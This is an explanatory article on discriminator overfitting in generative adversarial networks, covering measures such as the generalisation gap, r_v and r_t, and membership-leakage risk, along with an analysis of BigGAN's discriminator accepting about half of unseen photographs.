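# Discriminator overfitting in generative adversarial networks, and whether generated images copy training images

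## What does a discriminator do, and what would it mean for it to memorise?

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a machine-learning system that produces new images resembling those in a given collection, the training set. It consists of two neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable values (parameters) that training changes little by little. The generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent vector, into an image. The discriminator takes an image and returns a score for how likely it is to come from the training set rather than the generator. The two networks train against each other, with the discriminator getting better at telling the two kinds of image apart and the generator getting better at producing images that score highly. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to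 a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

The training set is finite, so the discriminator receives the same images repeatedly. It may come to give those images higher scores than new images of the same kind. This is discriminator overfitting, and it is evidence that the discriminator has memorised some of its training data. Memorisation matters because the generator learns about the training images only through the discriminator, so a discriminator that memorises might lead to a generator that copies. It also matters for privacy, because training images are often photographs or medical scans of people, and the fact that someone's picture is in the set can itself be private.

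### One round of training

Goodfellow and colleagues set out the procedure as a loop. One pass through it goes as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of latent vectors at random and run them through the generator to get a batch of images.
2. Draw an equally large batch of images from the training set.
3. Score both batches with the discriminator, then change its parameters slightly, so that the training images score closer to 1 and the generated images closer to 0.
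4. Draw new latent vectors, generate images from them and score these. Then leave the discriminator as it is and change the generator's parameters slightly, so that its images score higher.

The loop allows several discriminator updates for each generator update, but in the paper that introduced GANs, Goodfellow and colleagues used one, the option that takes the least computation. They explained that fully training the discriminator before each generator update would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, cause overfitting. Alternating the updates only delays overfitting, because a long training run still updates the discriminator many times on the same images.

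The fourth step is the step that matters for copying. To change the generator's parameters, the training program computes a gradient, which measures how much the score would rise or fall if each parameter moved a little. The calculation runs backwards from the score, through the discriminator to each pixel of the generated image, and then through the generator. It might show that a face would score higher with slightly darker pixels around the eyes. The calculation does not use any training images.

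Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that GANs may have a statistical advantage because the generator learns only from gradients passed through the discriminator, so parts of the training images are not copied directly into the generator's parameters. Goodfellow's later *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) goes further and calls GANs resistant to overfitting for this reason. The generator does learn only indirectly from the training images, but the discriminator's parameters are learned from those images, and every gradient depends on those parameters. Experiments are needed to determine how much detail about a single photograph can reach the generator this way.

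### The objective and the best possible discriminator

Write $D(x)$ for the score of an image $x$, a number between 0 and 1, and $G(z)$ for the image that the generator makes from a latent vector $z$. The two networks then play a game over a single quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is the average of $\log D(x)$ over real images, and the second is the average of $\log(1 - D)$ over generated ones. Training the discriminator raises the sum, and training the generator lowers it. If real images score 0.9 and generated images score 0.2, the sum is $\log 0.9 + \log 0.8$, or about −0.33. If the generator improves until its images score 0.6, the sum falls to about −1.02.

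In practice, the generator is usually trained to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead of minimising $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$, as Goodfellow and colleagues suggest. Early in training, its images are poor and score close to 0. At such scores, $\log(1 - D)$ barely changes with the discriminator's raw output (before conversion to a number between 0 and 1), so the generator receives very little gradient. For an image that scores 0.01, the slope with respect to the raw output has magnitude 0.01 for $\log(1 - D)$ and 0.99 for $\log D$.

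For any fixed generator there is a best possible discriminator, and its formula is short:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ is the probability (strictly, the density) of the image $x$ among real images, and $p_g(x)$ is its probability among generated ones. In the proof, each image contributes $a \log y + b \log(1-y)$ to the objective, where $a = p_{\text{data}}(x)$, $b = p_g(x)$ and $y$ is the score. This expression can be maximised separately for each image, and it is largest at $y = a/(a+b)$.

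For example, suppose that 3% of real photographs and 1% of generated ones show a person with glasses, and that the two groups differ in no other way. Among 1,000 real and 1,000 generated pictures, 30 real and 10 generated ones show glasses. A picture with glasses is therefore real in 30 cases out of 40, so the best possible score for it is 0.75. If the generator improved until 3% of its pictures showed glasses, that score would fall to 0.5.

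When the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones, the best discriminator scores every image 0.5, and the objective equals $-\log 4$, about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that this is the lowest value a generator can reach against the best discriminator, and that only the real distribution reaches it. The proof assumes networks with no limit on what they can represent. It also takes $p_{\text{data}}$ to be the distribution the training images come from. If $p_{\text{data}}$ were the finite training set instead, the ideal generator would reproduce the training images exactly.

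The formula also gives a way to recognise memorising. Under $D^*$, a score depends only on how common such an image is among real and among generated images, not on whether that exact image was in the training set. The right score for every photograph of a person with glasses is 0.75, but a discriminator that had memorised its 30 training photographs of people with glasses would score each of those near 1 and new ones lower. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* points out that a discriminator in effect estimates the ratio of $p_{\text{data}}$ to $p_g$ by supervised learning, so it has the usual weaknesses of supervised learning, including overfitting.

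Some discriminators return a score that can be any number, rather than a probability. The Wasserstein GAN uses one, which researchers call a critic, and training limits how quickly its score may change between similar images. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) includes this GAN in its survey of variants. A critic can still favour the images it trained on.

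### Overfitting in a classifier and in a generative model

To test whether a model has learned something general, developers train it on one part of their data, the training set, and test it on another part from the same source, the held-out set. Held-out images are also called validation or test images. If a classifier, a network that assigns labels, labels 99% of the training images correctly and 80% of the held-out ones, it has overfitted, and the gap of 19 percentage points measures the overfitting.

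Shateri, Messina and colleagues (2023), in *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack*, find no generally accepted notion of overfitting for generative models. A latent vector has no correct image, so there are no right answers to count. A GAN also produces images without calculating how probable a given image is, which rules out comparing the probabilities of training and held-out images. *LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017) adds that overfitting is harder to detect in generative models than in classifiers because they have no equivalent of a classifier's confidence in a label. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) cites several recent studies in which the loss, the quantity that training minimises, was a poor guide to a generative model's quality, whether measured on training or test data.

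The discriminator is a classifier, however, and for it the comparison works. One scores the training images and the held-out images and subtracts the averages:

$$\text{gap} = \text{average } D(\text{training images}) - \text{average } D(\text{held-out images})$$

Some researchers average $\log D$ instead. Shateri and colleagues show how the gap opens in a GAN trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At first the discriminator gave high scores to both training and test digits, and very low scores to generated ones. After 100 passes through the data, all three groups scored about the same, roughly as the theory predicts. After several hundred more, the training digits scored high again, but the test digits scored as low as the generated ones. The test digits are real, so each of those low scores is a mistake. The generated digits still looked realistic at that stage,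 so looking at them would not have revealed the change.

Such a gap shows that the discriminator treats its training images differently. Because the gap is an average, it does not show which images cause it or how much detail about any of them the network has stored.

### Overfitting, copying, collapse and leakage

Researchers use "overfitting" for several things. De Mitri and colleagues use it for a network that can only reproduce samples from its training set. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) counts too little variety in the output as a form of overfitting. *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* (2020) looks for overfitting in the generator, not the discriminator. To keep these uses apart, we can imagine a hospital that trains a GAN on 5,000 chest X-rays and holds back another 1,000.

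Discriminator overfitting would mean that the discriminator scores the 5,000 training X-rays systematically higher than the 1,000 others. This difference alone doesn't show what the generated X-rays look like.

A generator that memorised would produce X-rays that lie closer to particular training X-rays than fresh X-rays from the same hospital do. Shateri and colleagues measure this by dividing the average distance from a held-out image to the nearest training image by the average distance from a generated image to the nearest training image. A value above 1 points to memorisation. But an average can hide a few copies, and van den Burg and Williams (2021) argue in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* that one should expect a few. They describe overfitting as a global property of a model, typically caused by training for too long, and memorisation as local, so a model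 can generalise well where it has plenty of examples and still memorise an unusual one elsewhere. They measure memorisation by how much more probable an image becomes when it is in the training set. A score of 10 on their logarithmic scale means about 22,000 times more probable. This measure requires a model that assigns probabilities to images, so it does not apply directly to GANs.

A theoretical result on diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps, shows that a generative model can overfit without copying its training data. In *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified mathematical model of diffusion training. They prove that the training loss can fall to zero without the diffusion model reproducing its training samples, although it does not generalise well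 at that point either. Diffusion models have no discriminator, so the result proves nothing about GANs.

In mode collapse, a generator loses the variety of the real data and produces only a few prototypes, as Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues describe in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned of this as "the Helvetica scenario", which can arise when the generator trains for too long without updates to the discriminator. The hospital's generator might produce the same X-ray repeatedly, and that X-ray need not belong to any patient. A generator could also copy all 5,000 X-rays without any mode collapse.

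The usual quality score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) introduced by Heusel and colleagues, does not detect such copying. It passes real and generated images through an existing image-recognition network called Inception, summarises each group by the mean and spread of its features, and measures the distance between the two summaries. A lower score is better. Van den Burg and Williams observe that a model that had memorised its entire training set would get a nearly perfect score.

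Membership leakage lets an outsider infer whether a particular record was in a model's training set. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) defined this task, membership inference, for classifiers in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. The attacker has the record and access to the model. Hayes and colleagues applied the task to generative models and distinguished white-box access, where the attacker has the model's parameters, from black-box access, where the attacker sees only its outputs. If the hospital's X-rays all came from patients with one disease, correctly inferring that a patient's X-ray was in the training set would reveal that patient's diagnosis.

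An overfitted discriminator can leak information about its training data even if the generator has never produced anything close to a training image. Someone who obtained the discriminator could pick out likely training X-rays by their high scores. It therefore matters a good deal which of the two networks a developer releases. *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) describes the discriminator as "a training device". The generator works without it once training is over, so a developer can publish the generator and keep the discriminator private.

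### Where discriminators are in use in 2026

Many current image systems use a discriminator to help train another kind of model, such as a faster version of a diffusion model. Diffusion models need many steps per image, so developers train a "student" network to do the same work in one to four steps. This is called distillation, and a discriminator helps keep the student's images sharp. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) lists two released models of this type, SD3.5 Turbo and FLUX Schnell. The four-step versions of *Mage-Flow* (2026), a model for generating and editing images, were also trained with a discriminator, and *One-Forcing* (2026) describes similar methods for video.

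*ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) uses only an adversarial objective for this purpose. The student starts as a copy of a diffusion model and trains against a critic on 500,000 real images with captions. Starting from SDXL, it reaches an FID of 11.03 in a single step, better than SDXL itself achieves in many steps. Late in training, image quality declined in a way that resembled discriminator overfitting, but the standard remedy of randomly altering the images before the critic scores them hardly helped. Li and colleagues trace the decline to a random transformation inside the critic that stayed fixed throughout training. When they replaced it with a freshly drawn one, the critic's ability to separate real from generated images almost disappeared. This test didn't compare training images with held-out ones, so it can't show whether the critic had also memorised training images. It does show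 that a decline in quality is weak evidence of memorising.

Discriminators also help train image autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and then rebuild it. NVIDIA trained the autoencoder in *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) on about 153 million images and used a discriminator throughout training.

Some of these systems do expose the generator directly to training images. NVIDIA's autoencoder also trains on the pixel-by-pixel difference between each rebuilt image and the original, so it learns directly from the training images. A student that begins as a copy of a diffusion model inherits whatever that model learned from its own training images before any discriminator was involved. In the method behind FLUX Schnell, another model generates the examples that the discriminator treats as real, so a discriminator that memorised them would be memorising synthetic images.

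## How do researchers measure discriminator overfitting?

Most methods of measuring discriminator overfitting compare the discriminator's scores for training images, held-out images from the same source, and generated images. An overfitted discriminator scores the held-out images lower than the training images and, in severe cases, no higher than the generated ones.

The generalisation gap is the difference between the discriminator's average scores for training and held-out images. Averaging the logarithms of the scores instead of the scores themselves matters when some scores are close to 0. For example, if two held-out images score 0.1 and 0.01, their scores differ by only 0.09, but the natural logarithms differ by 2.3. A few scores near 0 can therefore dominate the average of the logarithms.

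*An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks* (2018) uses "generalization gap" differently, to mean how much farther generated images lie from held-out images than from training images. To imitate a generator that copies, the study mixed training images with other real images and treated the mixture as generated output. The gap grew with the share of training images for all but two of the metrics tried. This gap describes the generator, and it need not rise when the discriminator's gap does.

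### Losses on training and validation images

In a Wasserstein GAN, the critic's own loss can serve as the test. The critic trains to make the following difference as large as possible (the loss is the same quantity with its sign reversed):

$$\mathbb{E}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}[D(G(z))]$$

The difference between the critic's average scores for real and generated images equals the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions when the critic is the best possible one. This distance is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, measured as the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. The difference should therefore shrink as the generator improves, which makes it a convenient indicator of image quality. In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) trained a GAN on photographs of bedrooms and found that the difference converged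 towards a minimum.

To induce overfitting, Gulrajani and colleagues then trained large networks on 1,000 randomly chosen MNIST digits, without the usual measures against overfitting. They plotted the difference for both training and validation digits. The two curves diverged with both methods used to limit how quickly the critic's score may change, which were clipping its parameters to a narrow range and penalizing its gradient. With the gradient penalty, the training curve rose gradually while the validation curve fell. The researchers attribute this to the critic overfitting faster than the generator.

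Once the training and validation curves diverge, Gulrajani and colleagues write, "all bets are off" about whether the loss reflects image quality. Suppose that the critic at first gives an average score of 5 to training digits, 5 to validation digits and 1 to generated ones. The difference between real and generated digits is 4 on either set. Later the averages are 8, 2 and 1, so the difference is 7 on the training set and 1 on the validation set. The generator seems to have become worse by the first measure and better by the second, but the generated digits may not have changed at all. The training difference rose because the critic learned to give particular digits higher scores, and the validation difference fell because it no longer scored unfamiliar real digits as real. Neither difference is now a good estimate of the distance between real and generated digits.

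Training the critic more does not solve this. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* that the theory requires a critic trained until it stops improving. Such a critic would overfit the empirical distribution, which gives equal probability to each training image and none to anything else.

### Accuracy on training and validation images

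An ordinary discriminator classifies an image as real if its score is above 0.5 and as generated if its score is below 0.5, so researchers can measure its accuracy as they would for any classifier. *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) did this for BigGAN, a large GAN that generates images by category, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small images in ten categories. With only 10% or 20% of the images, the discriminator's training accuracy quickly approached 100%, while its validation accuracy kept falling, to below 30%. In the 10% run, FID began to rise soon after training started, and the model then collapsed.

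A discriminator that was merely unsure about new images would have an accuracy of about 50%, the same as random guessing. The validation images are all real, so an accuracy below 30% means that the discriminator classified more than 70% of them as generated.

These curves are evidence of overfitting because training and validation accuracy moved in opposite directions. A fall in validation accuracy alone would not be enough. If the generator became perfect, no discriminator could tell real images from generated ones, and accuracy would drop to about 50% on both training and validation images.

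Even with all of CIFAR-10, the gap kept growing throughout training. BigGAN already used spectral normalisation, a common method of limiting how sharply a network's output can change. Its developers had seen a similar gap on ImageNet, which has more than a million images, so overfitting is not confined to very small datasets.

The curves show that the discriminator classified almost every training image differently from most unseen ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it was "simply memorizing" the training set. But to classify an image correctly, a network needs to retain only enough about it to put its score on the correct side of the decision threshold, which could be far less than the whole image.

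Accuracy can also be the same for training and held-out images even when the discriminator scores them differently. If it gave every training image 0.99 and every held-out image 0.6, it would be 100% accurate on both groups, although their average scores would differ by 0.39.

Accuracy curves are useful for comparing discriminators trained on the same data. In *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training*, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) plotted them for two discriminators trained on 1,000 face photographs. The first, a standard design, performed poorly on validation faces, even though the training procedure randomly altered the images to reduce overfitting. The second was a small trainable classifier on top of DINO, an existing image network whose parameters stayed fixed, and it was more accurate on real validation faces.

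### Score histograms and the measures r_v and r_t

In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) trained StyleGAN2, a GAN known for photorealistic faces, on random subsets of FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs. For each group of images, they recorded histograms of the discriminator's raw outputs, before conversion to a probability, rather than a single average. A positive output means the image is judged more likely real, and a negative output means it is judged more likely generated.

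The histograms for real and generated faces overlapped at first but drifted apart during training. FID began to worsen at about the point where they no longer overlapped enough. This happened earlier when there was less training data. Karras and colleagues always calculated FID against all the available faces, not just the training subset, so that scores from different runs could be compared.

A widening gap between the scores of real and generated images does not prove overfitting, because a discriminator that is simply improving also separates the two. The validation faces are stronger evidence. As overfitting set in, the discriminator scored them increasingly like generated faces, and its accuracy on them dropped.

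The damage also appeared in the generator's gradients, which became very simple over time because the discriminator's score depended on only a few features. The generator's images could then make no sense in other respects and still score just as well.

Karras and colleagues turned these observations into two measures. The first uses validation images:

$$r_v = \frac{\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{train}}] - \mathbb{E}[D_{\text{val}}]}{\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{train}}] - \mathbb{E}[D_{\text{gen}}]}$$

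Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, and $D_{\text{train}}$, $D_{\text{val}}$ and $D_{\text{gen}}$ are the raw outputs for training, validation and generated images. The numerator is the generalisation gap, and the denominator is the distance between the averages for training and generated images. If the averages are 2 for training images, −1 for validation images and −2 for generated ones, then

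$$r_v = \frac{2 - (-1)}{2 - (-2)} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75$$

One measure of overfitting compares the discriminator's average scores for training, validation and generated images. A value of 0 means no overfitting, and a value of 1 means that validation images score the same as generated ones on average. At 0.75, the average validation score is three quarters of the way from the average training score to the average generated score.

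The second measure uses only training images:

$$r_t = \mathbb{E}[\text{sign}(D_{\text{train}})]$$

The sign is +1 for a positive output and −1 for a negative one. If a share $p$ of the training images has positive outputs, the average sign, $r_t$, is $p - (1 - p)$, or $2p - 1$. An $r_t$ of 0.6 therefore means that 80% of training images have positive outputs. Karras and colleagues averaged over 256 images, in four batches of 64.

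They designed both measures to control how strongly to alter the images that the discriminator receives during training. Both worked, and they adopted $r_t$ because someone short of training data can rarely spare a validation set. Their target of 0.6 for $r_t$ produced good images, but it does not mark a boundary between a discriminator that memorises and one that doesn't.

$r_v$ is a ratio, so it does not measure the size of the gap. Averages of 0.02, −0.01 and −0.02 also give 0.75, but the gap is then only 0.03, which might be chance variation among 256 images. When training and generated images score almost the same, the denominator is close to zero and $r_v$ can vary widely.

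The weakness of $r_t$ is more serious. Because it doesn't use held-out images, it cannot distinguish a discriminator that has memorised the training set from one that is simply good at its task. Suppose a generator still produces blurred faces, and the discriminator has correctly learned that real faces are sharp. The discriminator gives every real face a positive score, whether or not it has trained on that face, so $r_t$ is 1, the value for complete overfitting. But it scores training and validation faces alike, so $r_v$ is 0. A discriminator that had memorised every training face and rejected all others would also have an $r_t$ of 1.

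The measure also depends on zero being a meaningful dividing line, as it is for StyleGAN2's loss. In a Wasserstein GAN, adding 10 to every score doesn't affect training, but it could make every negative score positive. It would not change the gap or $r_v$.

### Other signs that need no held-out images

*Deceive D* (Jiang, Dai and colleagues, 2021) extended $r_t$ to generated images. One variant applies the same calculation to generated images with the sign reversed, and another averages that result with $r_t$. If 80% of training images score above zero and 90% of generated images score below it, $r_t$ is 0.6, the generated-image value is 0.8 and the average is 0.7. All three rise when the discriminator separates training images from generated ones more reliably, whatever the reason.

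Jiang and colleagues made a more informative comparison by training two StyleGAN2 models that differed only in the amount of data, one on 7,000 faces and the other on 70,000. The discriminator's scores for real and generated faces diverged much faster in the smaller run. Late in that run, the discriminator classified every input correctly and with high confidence, while FID worsened. The shortage of data must therefore have caused the faster divergence. However, part of the effect could have come through the generator, because worse images are easier to recognise as generated, so even this comparison does not isolate memorising.

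A fall in the discriminator's loss may also indicate overfitting. In the experiments of *On Leveraging Pretrained GANs for Generation with Limited Data* (2020), the loss stayed between roughly 0.8 and 1.3 when training went well. If it fell to between 0.5 and 0.7 and stayed there, overfitting had probably begun and it might be time to stop training. These ranges come from one set-up, and a different loss function would have different ones.

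*DigGAN* (2022) uses gradients instead of scores, comparing how steeply the discriminator's output changes around training images and around generated ones. Across several datasets, the difference was larger with less training data. The paper suggests that this imbalance is one reason GANs do badly with little data. That claim is about unstable training, and the comparison doesn't test for memorisation.

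Inferring overfitting from image quality is even riskier. *Improving Discriminator Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a discriminator to correct the output of an already trained diffusion model, and varies the discriminator's training data from 500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. It describes FID and output variety as getting worse with more training images and attributes this to discriminator overfitting, but overfitting normally decreases with more data.

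*Deciding When to Switch* (2026) explains why held-out images are hard to replace. It treats the discriminator as a statistical test of whether real and generated images differ, and uses the accumulated evidence to decide when to switch from updating the discriminator to updating the generator. To support a conclusion about real images in general, the test needs images that neither network has trained on. Without them, the conclusion applies only to the training set, which developers usually treat as representative of the wider population.

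### What a gap between averages misses

Two groups of scores can have nearly the same average and still be easy to tell apart, or have different averages and overlap almost completely. Shateri and colleagues therefore propose measuring the overlap itself with the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

$$\rho = \int \sqrt{p_{\text{train}}(s)\, p_{\text{held-out}}(s)}\; ds$$

Here $p_{\text{train}}(s)$ and $p_{\text{held-out}}(s)$ describe how common each score $s$ is in the two groups. The coefficient is 1 if the score distributions are identical and 0 if they do not overlap, so a low value indicates overfitting.

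If both groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula reduces to $\rho = \exp(-g^2/8\sigma^2)$, where $g$ is the gap between the averages. For a gap of 0.1, $\rho$ is about 0.61 when the standard deviation is 0.05 and about 0.97 when it is 0.2. The larger standard deviation makes it much harder to tell from a score whether an image belongs to the training set.

Shateri and colleagues found this effect in three GANs trained on a tenth of MNIST. One was an ordinary GAN, and the other two used a design meant to leak less about the training data, one at a weaker setting and one at a stronger setting. To test for leakage, they tried to pick out the training digits from all of MNIST by score. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

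| GAN | Gap between averages | Overlap $\rho$ | Training digits correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 0.86 | 31.9% |
| Modified, weaker setting | 0.03 | 0.95 | 21.9% |
| Modified, stronger setting | 0.04 | 0.99 | 11.3% |

The gap between the average scores hardly changed and was slightly larger in the last case, even though identification had fallen almost to the level of guessing, because the modified design had spread the scores out. A gap of 0.03 can therefore be harmless to privacy or not, depending on the spread.

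Calculating $\rho$ properly also requires held-out images. Shateri and colleagues suggest using generated images instead, because in their experiments the discriminator scored the two groups almost the same once the generator had become good. This substitution assumes that the two groups score alike, which is what one would want to check. If the discriminator generalised well but could still recognise generated images, $\rho$ would falsely indicate overfitting.

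### Testing with a separate discriminator

The measures so far describe the discriminator that trained the generator. To test whether the generator itself is biased towards its training images, some researchers train another discriminator that is not used in the generator's training. In *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) trained such a discriminator, which they called an independent critic, to give high scores to validation images and low scores to generated ones. They then used it to score training and test images, neither of which it had trained on.

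For generators trained on photographs of celebrities, the independent critic gave training images lower scores than test images, so the training images were more like the generated ones. In discriminator overfitting, training images score higher than test images. The patterns differ because the independent critic cannot have memorised the training images. If it scores them differently from test images, the likely reason is that the generator's output resembles them.

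The two kinds of test can disagree. In *Investigating Under and Overfitting in Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks*, Adlam, Weill and Kapoor (2019) trained GANs on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images with discriminators of different sizes. These discriminators could tell training images from generated ones but failed completely to tell test images from generated ones. The difference between their average scores for test and generated images stayed around zero, as expected from a random discriminator. Discriminators trained separately generalised well and gave no sign that the generators had overfitted.

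Adlam and colleagues nevertheless report no overfitting in the discriminators either. They define overfitting as an improvement on the training images that worsens performance on real images in general, and the result on test images stayed near zero rather than getting worse. The same discriminators would have an $r_v$ of about 1, which means complete overfitting, because they scored test images like generated ones. Adlam and colleagues call it "puzzling" that the generator could learn from a discriminator that fails to generalise at all.

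## Why did BigGAN's discriminator accept only half of unseen photographs?

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The paper's GANs had two to four times as many parameters as earlier ones and used batches eight times as large. The images were much better, and the best FID on ImageNet fell from 18.65 to 7.4. But training eventually collapsed, with image quality dropping from its highest level to its lowest within a few hundred iterations. Brock and colleagues therefore used copies of the networks saved before the collapse.

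While looking for the cause of the collapse, Brock and colleagues noticed that the discriminator's loss approached zero during training and then jumped when the collapse happened. A loss close to zero means that the discriminator classifies almost every training image and generated image correctly. One possible explanation was that it had memorised the training images. To test this, they ran discriminators from before the collapse on ImageNet's training and validation images and counted how many images the discriminators classified as real. The discriminators accepted more than 98% of the training images but only 50–55% of the validation images. This held for every regularisation method they tried (regularisation here means constraining the networks to steady training).

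### Memorising and the discriminator's job

Brock and colleagues concluded that the discriminator was memorising the training set. They did not regard this as a fault, because they saw its role as "not explicitly to generalize, but to distill the training data" and give the generator a useful signal. The generator had clearly received such a signal, since its images were the best anyone had produced from ImageNet. The training photographs closest to those images also looked different from them.

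The discriminator can memorise only a small amount of information about each training photograph, not the whole image. The version for images of 128 by 128 pixels has 88 million parameters, or about 73 per training photograph, and each photograph consists of 49,152 colour values.

An experiment on the smaller CIFAR-10 collection gives some support to the view that a discriminator can be useful without generalising. In *Consistency Regularization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared three GANs. The first was a standard GAN, whose discriminator did badly on held-out images. The second trained on randomly shifted and flipped photographs, which made its discriminator much more accurate on held-out images but left FID almost unchanged. The third also penalised the discriminator for scoring a photograph and its altered copy differently. Adding this penalty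 greatly improved FID but did not increase held-out accuracy. Accuracy on unseen photographs was therefore a poor guide to how useful the discriminator was for training the generator.

The alterations alone may have failed to improve FID for another reason. De Mitri and colleagues explain in their survey that altering only the real images teaches the generator to imitate the altered images. This could have cancelled out any benefit from reduced overfitting.

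Later researchers sometimes overstated what the BigGAN test showed. Kang, Shin and Park (2022), in *StudioGAN*, wrote that it showed the discriminator scoring images while "disregarding the realism of the generated images". The test used only real photographs, so it can't show this. A discriminator could reject half of all unseen photographs and still score a well-formed generated dog higher than a distorted one.

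### Neither a lookup table nor a judge of realism

The forum post *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?* describes why the figure of 50–55% is puzzling. A discriminator that worked like a lookup table, accepting only images in the training set, would accept close to 0% of the validation photographs, while one that had learned what makes a photograph realistic would accept close to 100%. BigGAN's discriminator was about halfway between the two.

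One commenter replied that 50% is what a coin flip would give, and that 0% would be more informative because one could reverse every answer and always be right. This would be true of a test with equal numbers of real and generated images, but every image in this test was real. A lookup table with its answers reversed would accept all the validation photographs, but it would also accept every generated image and reject every training photograph, so it would not be a good classifier.

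The post's author settled on the explanation that the network behaves "nonsensically" on anything other than its training images and the generator's output. There is a theoretical reason to expect this. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh, 2019) proves that finite sets of real and generated images will almost certainly have no image in common, even if the generator is perfect. A sufficiently powerful discriminator can therefore give every training image a 1 and every generated image a 0. Doing so lowers its training loss, which does not depend on its scores for any other image. In the paper's experiments with points drawn from two bell-shaped distributions, the discriminator's scores differed greatly from the ideal ones, even with enough points to describe both distributions well.

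This explains why the scores of unseen photographs might be unreliable, but not why half of them passed. Arbitrary scores could just as easily put 10% or 90% of the photographs above the threshold. The discriminators that Zhao and colleagues trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10 accepted fewer than 30% of validation images, so the share is not always close to 50%.

Another commenter suggested that the discriminator learns a fuzzy region around each training image. On this account, the generator is trained to get closer to the training images, and the discriminator pushes it away from smaller and smaller regions around them. The generator would then learn to produce new images only because training moves it through the space between the training images, and because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns. The commenter called the idea hand-waving, and nobody in the discussion tested it.

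If the discriminator accepts only images that fall within a region around some training photograph, its acceptance rate for unseen photographs should be higher with more training images and should fall as the regions shrink. The CIFAR-10 results fit both predictions, because validation accuracy was lower with less data and kept falling during training.

The regions may also have a minimum size. Thanh-Tung and colleagues point out that if a training image and a generated image must differ in score by a fixed amount, the score has to change more steeply as the two images become more alike. For a difference of 0.5, the average slope is 0.05 when the images are 10 units apart and 5 when they are 0.1 apart. Spectral normalisation limits the slope in BigGAN's discriminator, so the discriminator would have to give similar scores to very similar images, including some it has never seen. This would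 help explain why the acceptance rate was well above zero.

Comparing two separately trained discriminators would help decide between these explanations. If each accepted 52% of validation photographs arbitrarily, they would agree on about half of them. Much greater agreement would mean that their decisions depended partly on the photographs themselves.

### What does "no better than random guessing" mean?

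The validation images are all real, so the 50–55% figure is only the share of real photographs that score above a threshold. Brock and colleagues describe it as "no better than random guessing", but a discriminator that classified every image as real would get 100% on the same test without being able to tell real images from generated ones. To know whether the discriminator was guessing, one also needs to know how many generated images score above the threshold.

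As an illustration, suppose that 52% of validation photographs pass but only 5% of generated images do. The 5% is an assumption, not a reported result. The discriminator is then right about 52% of the photographs and 95% of the generated images. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is

$$\frac{52\% + 95\%}{2} = 73.5\%$$

This is far better than guessing. An unseen photograph would be about ten times as likely to pass as a generated image. If 52% of generated images also passed, the balanced accuracy would be 50%, and the discriminator would do no better than chance at telling new photographs from generated images.

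BigGAN's loss function gives some indication of which case is more likely. It uses the hinge loss, which for a training image $x$ and a generated image $G(z)$ is

$$\max(0,\, 1 - D(x)) + \max(0,\, 1 + D(G(z)))$$

Here $D$ is a raw score, and the natural threshold for passing is zero. A training image adds nothing to the loss once it scores above 1, and a generated image adds nothing once it scores below −1. A generated image that scores above zero adds more than 1, so the share of generated images that pass can't be larger than their average loss. If that average is 0.05, at most 5% pass.

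Brock and colleagues report that the discriminator's loss approached zero, so a low pass rate is plausible, but they give no pass rate for the discriminators they tested. They released the trained generators, but DeepMind withheld the discriminator to prevent further training, according to *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned*, an essay on why researchers stopped enlarging GANs. Other researchers therefore can't calculate the pass rate from the original networks.

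The hinge loss also suggests a simple reason for an acceptance rate close to half. It pushes training images towards scores above 1 and generated images towards scores below −1, and the threshold for acceptance is 0. Suppose the average scores are 1 for training photographs, 0 for validation photographs and −1 for generated images. If the validation scores were spread evenly around their average, about half of the validation photographs would be accepted. The measure $r_v$ would be 0.5, halfway to complete overfitting.

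The evidence of memorising still holds, because it comes from the difference between the discriminator's results on training and validation photographs and does not depend on generated images. Moving the threshold would change both percentages, but if the two groups had identical scores, no threshold could produce a gap between them.

### How might memorising disturb training?

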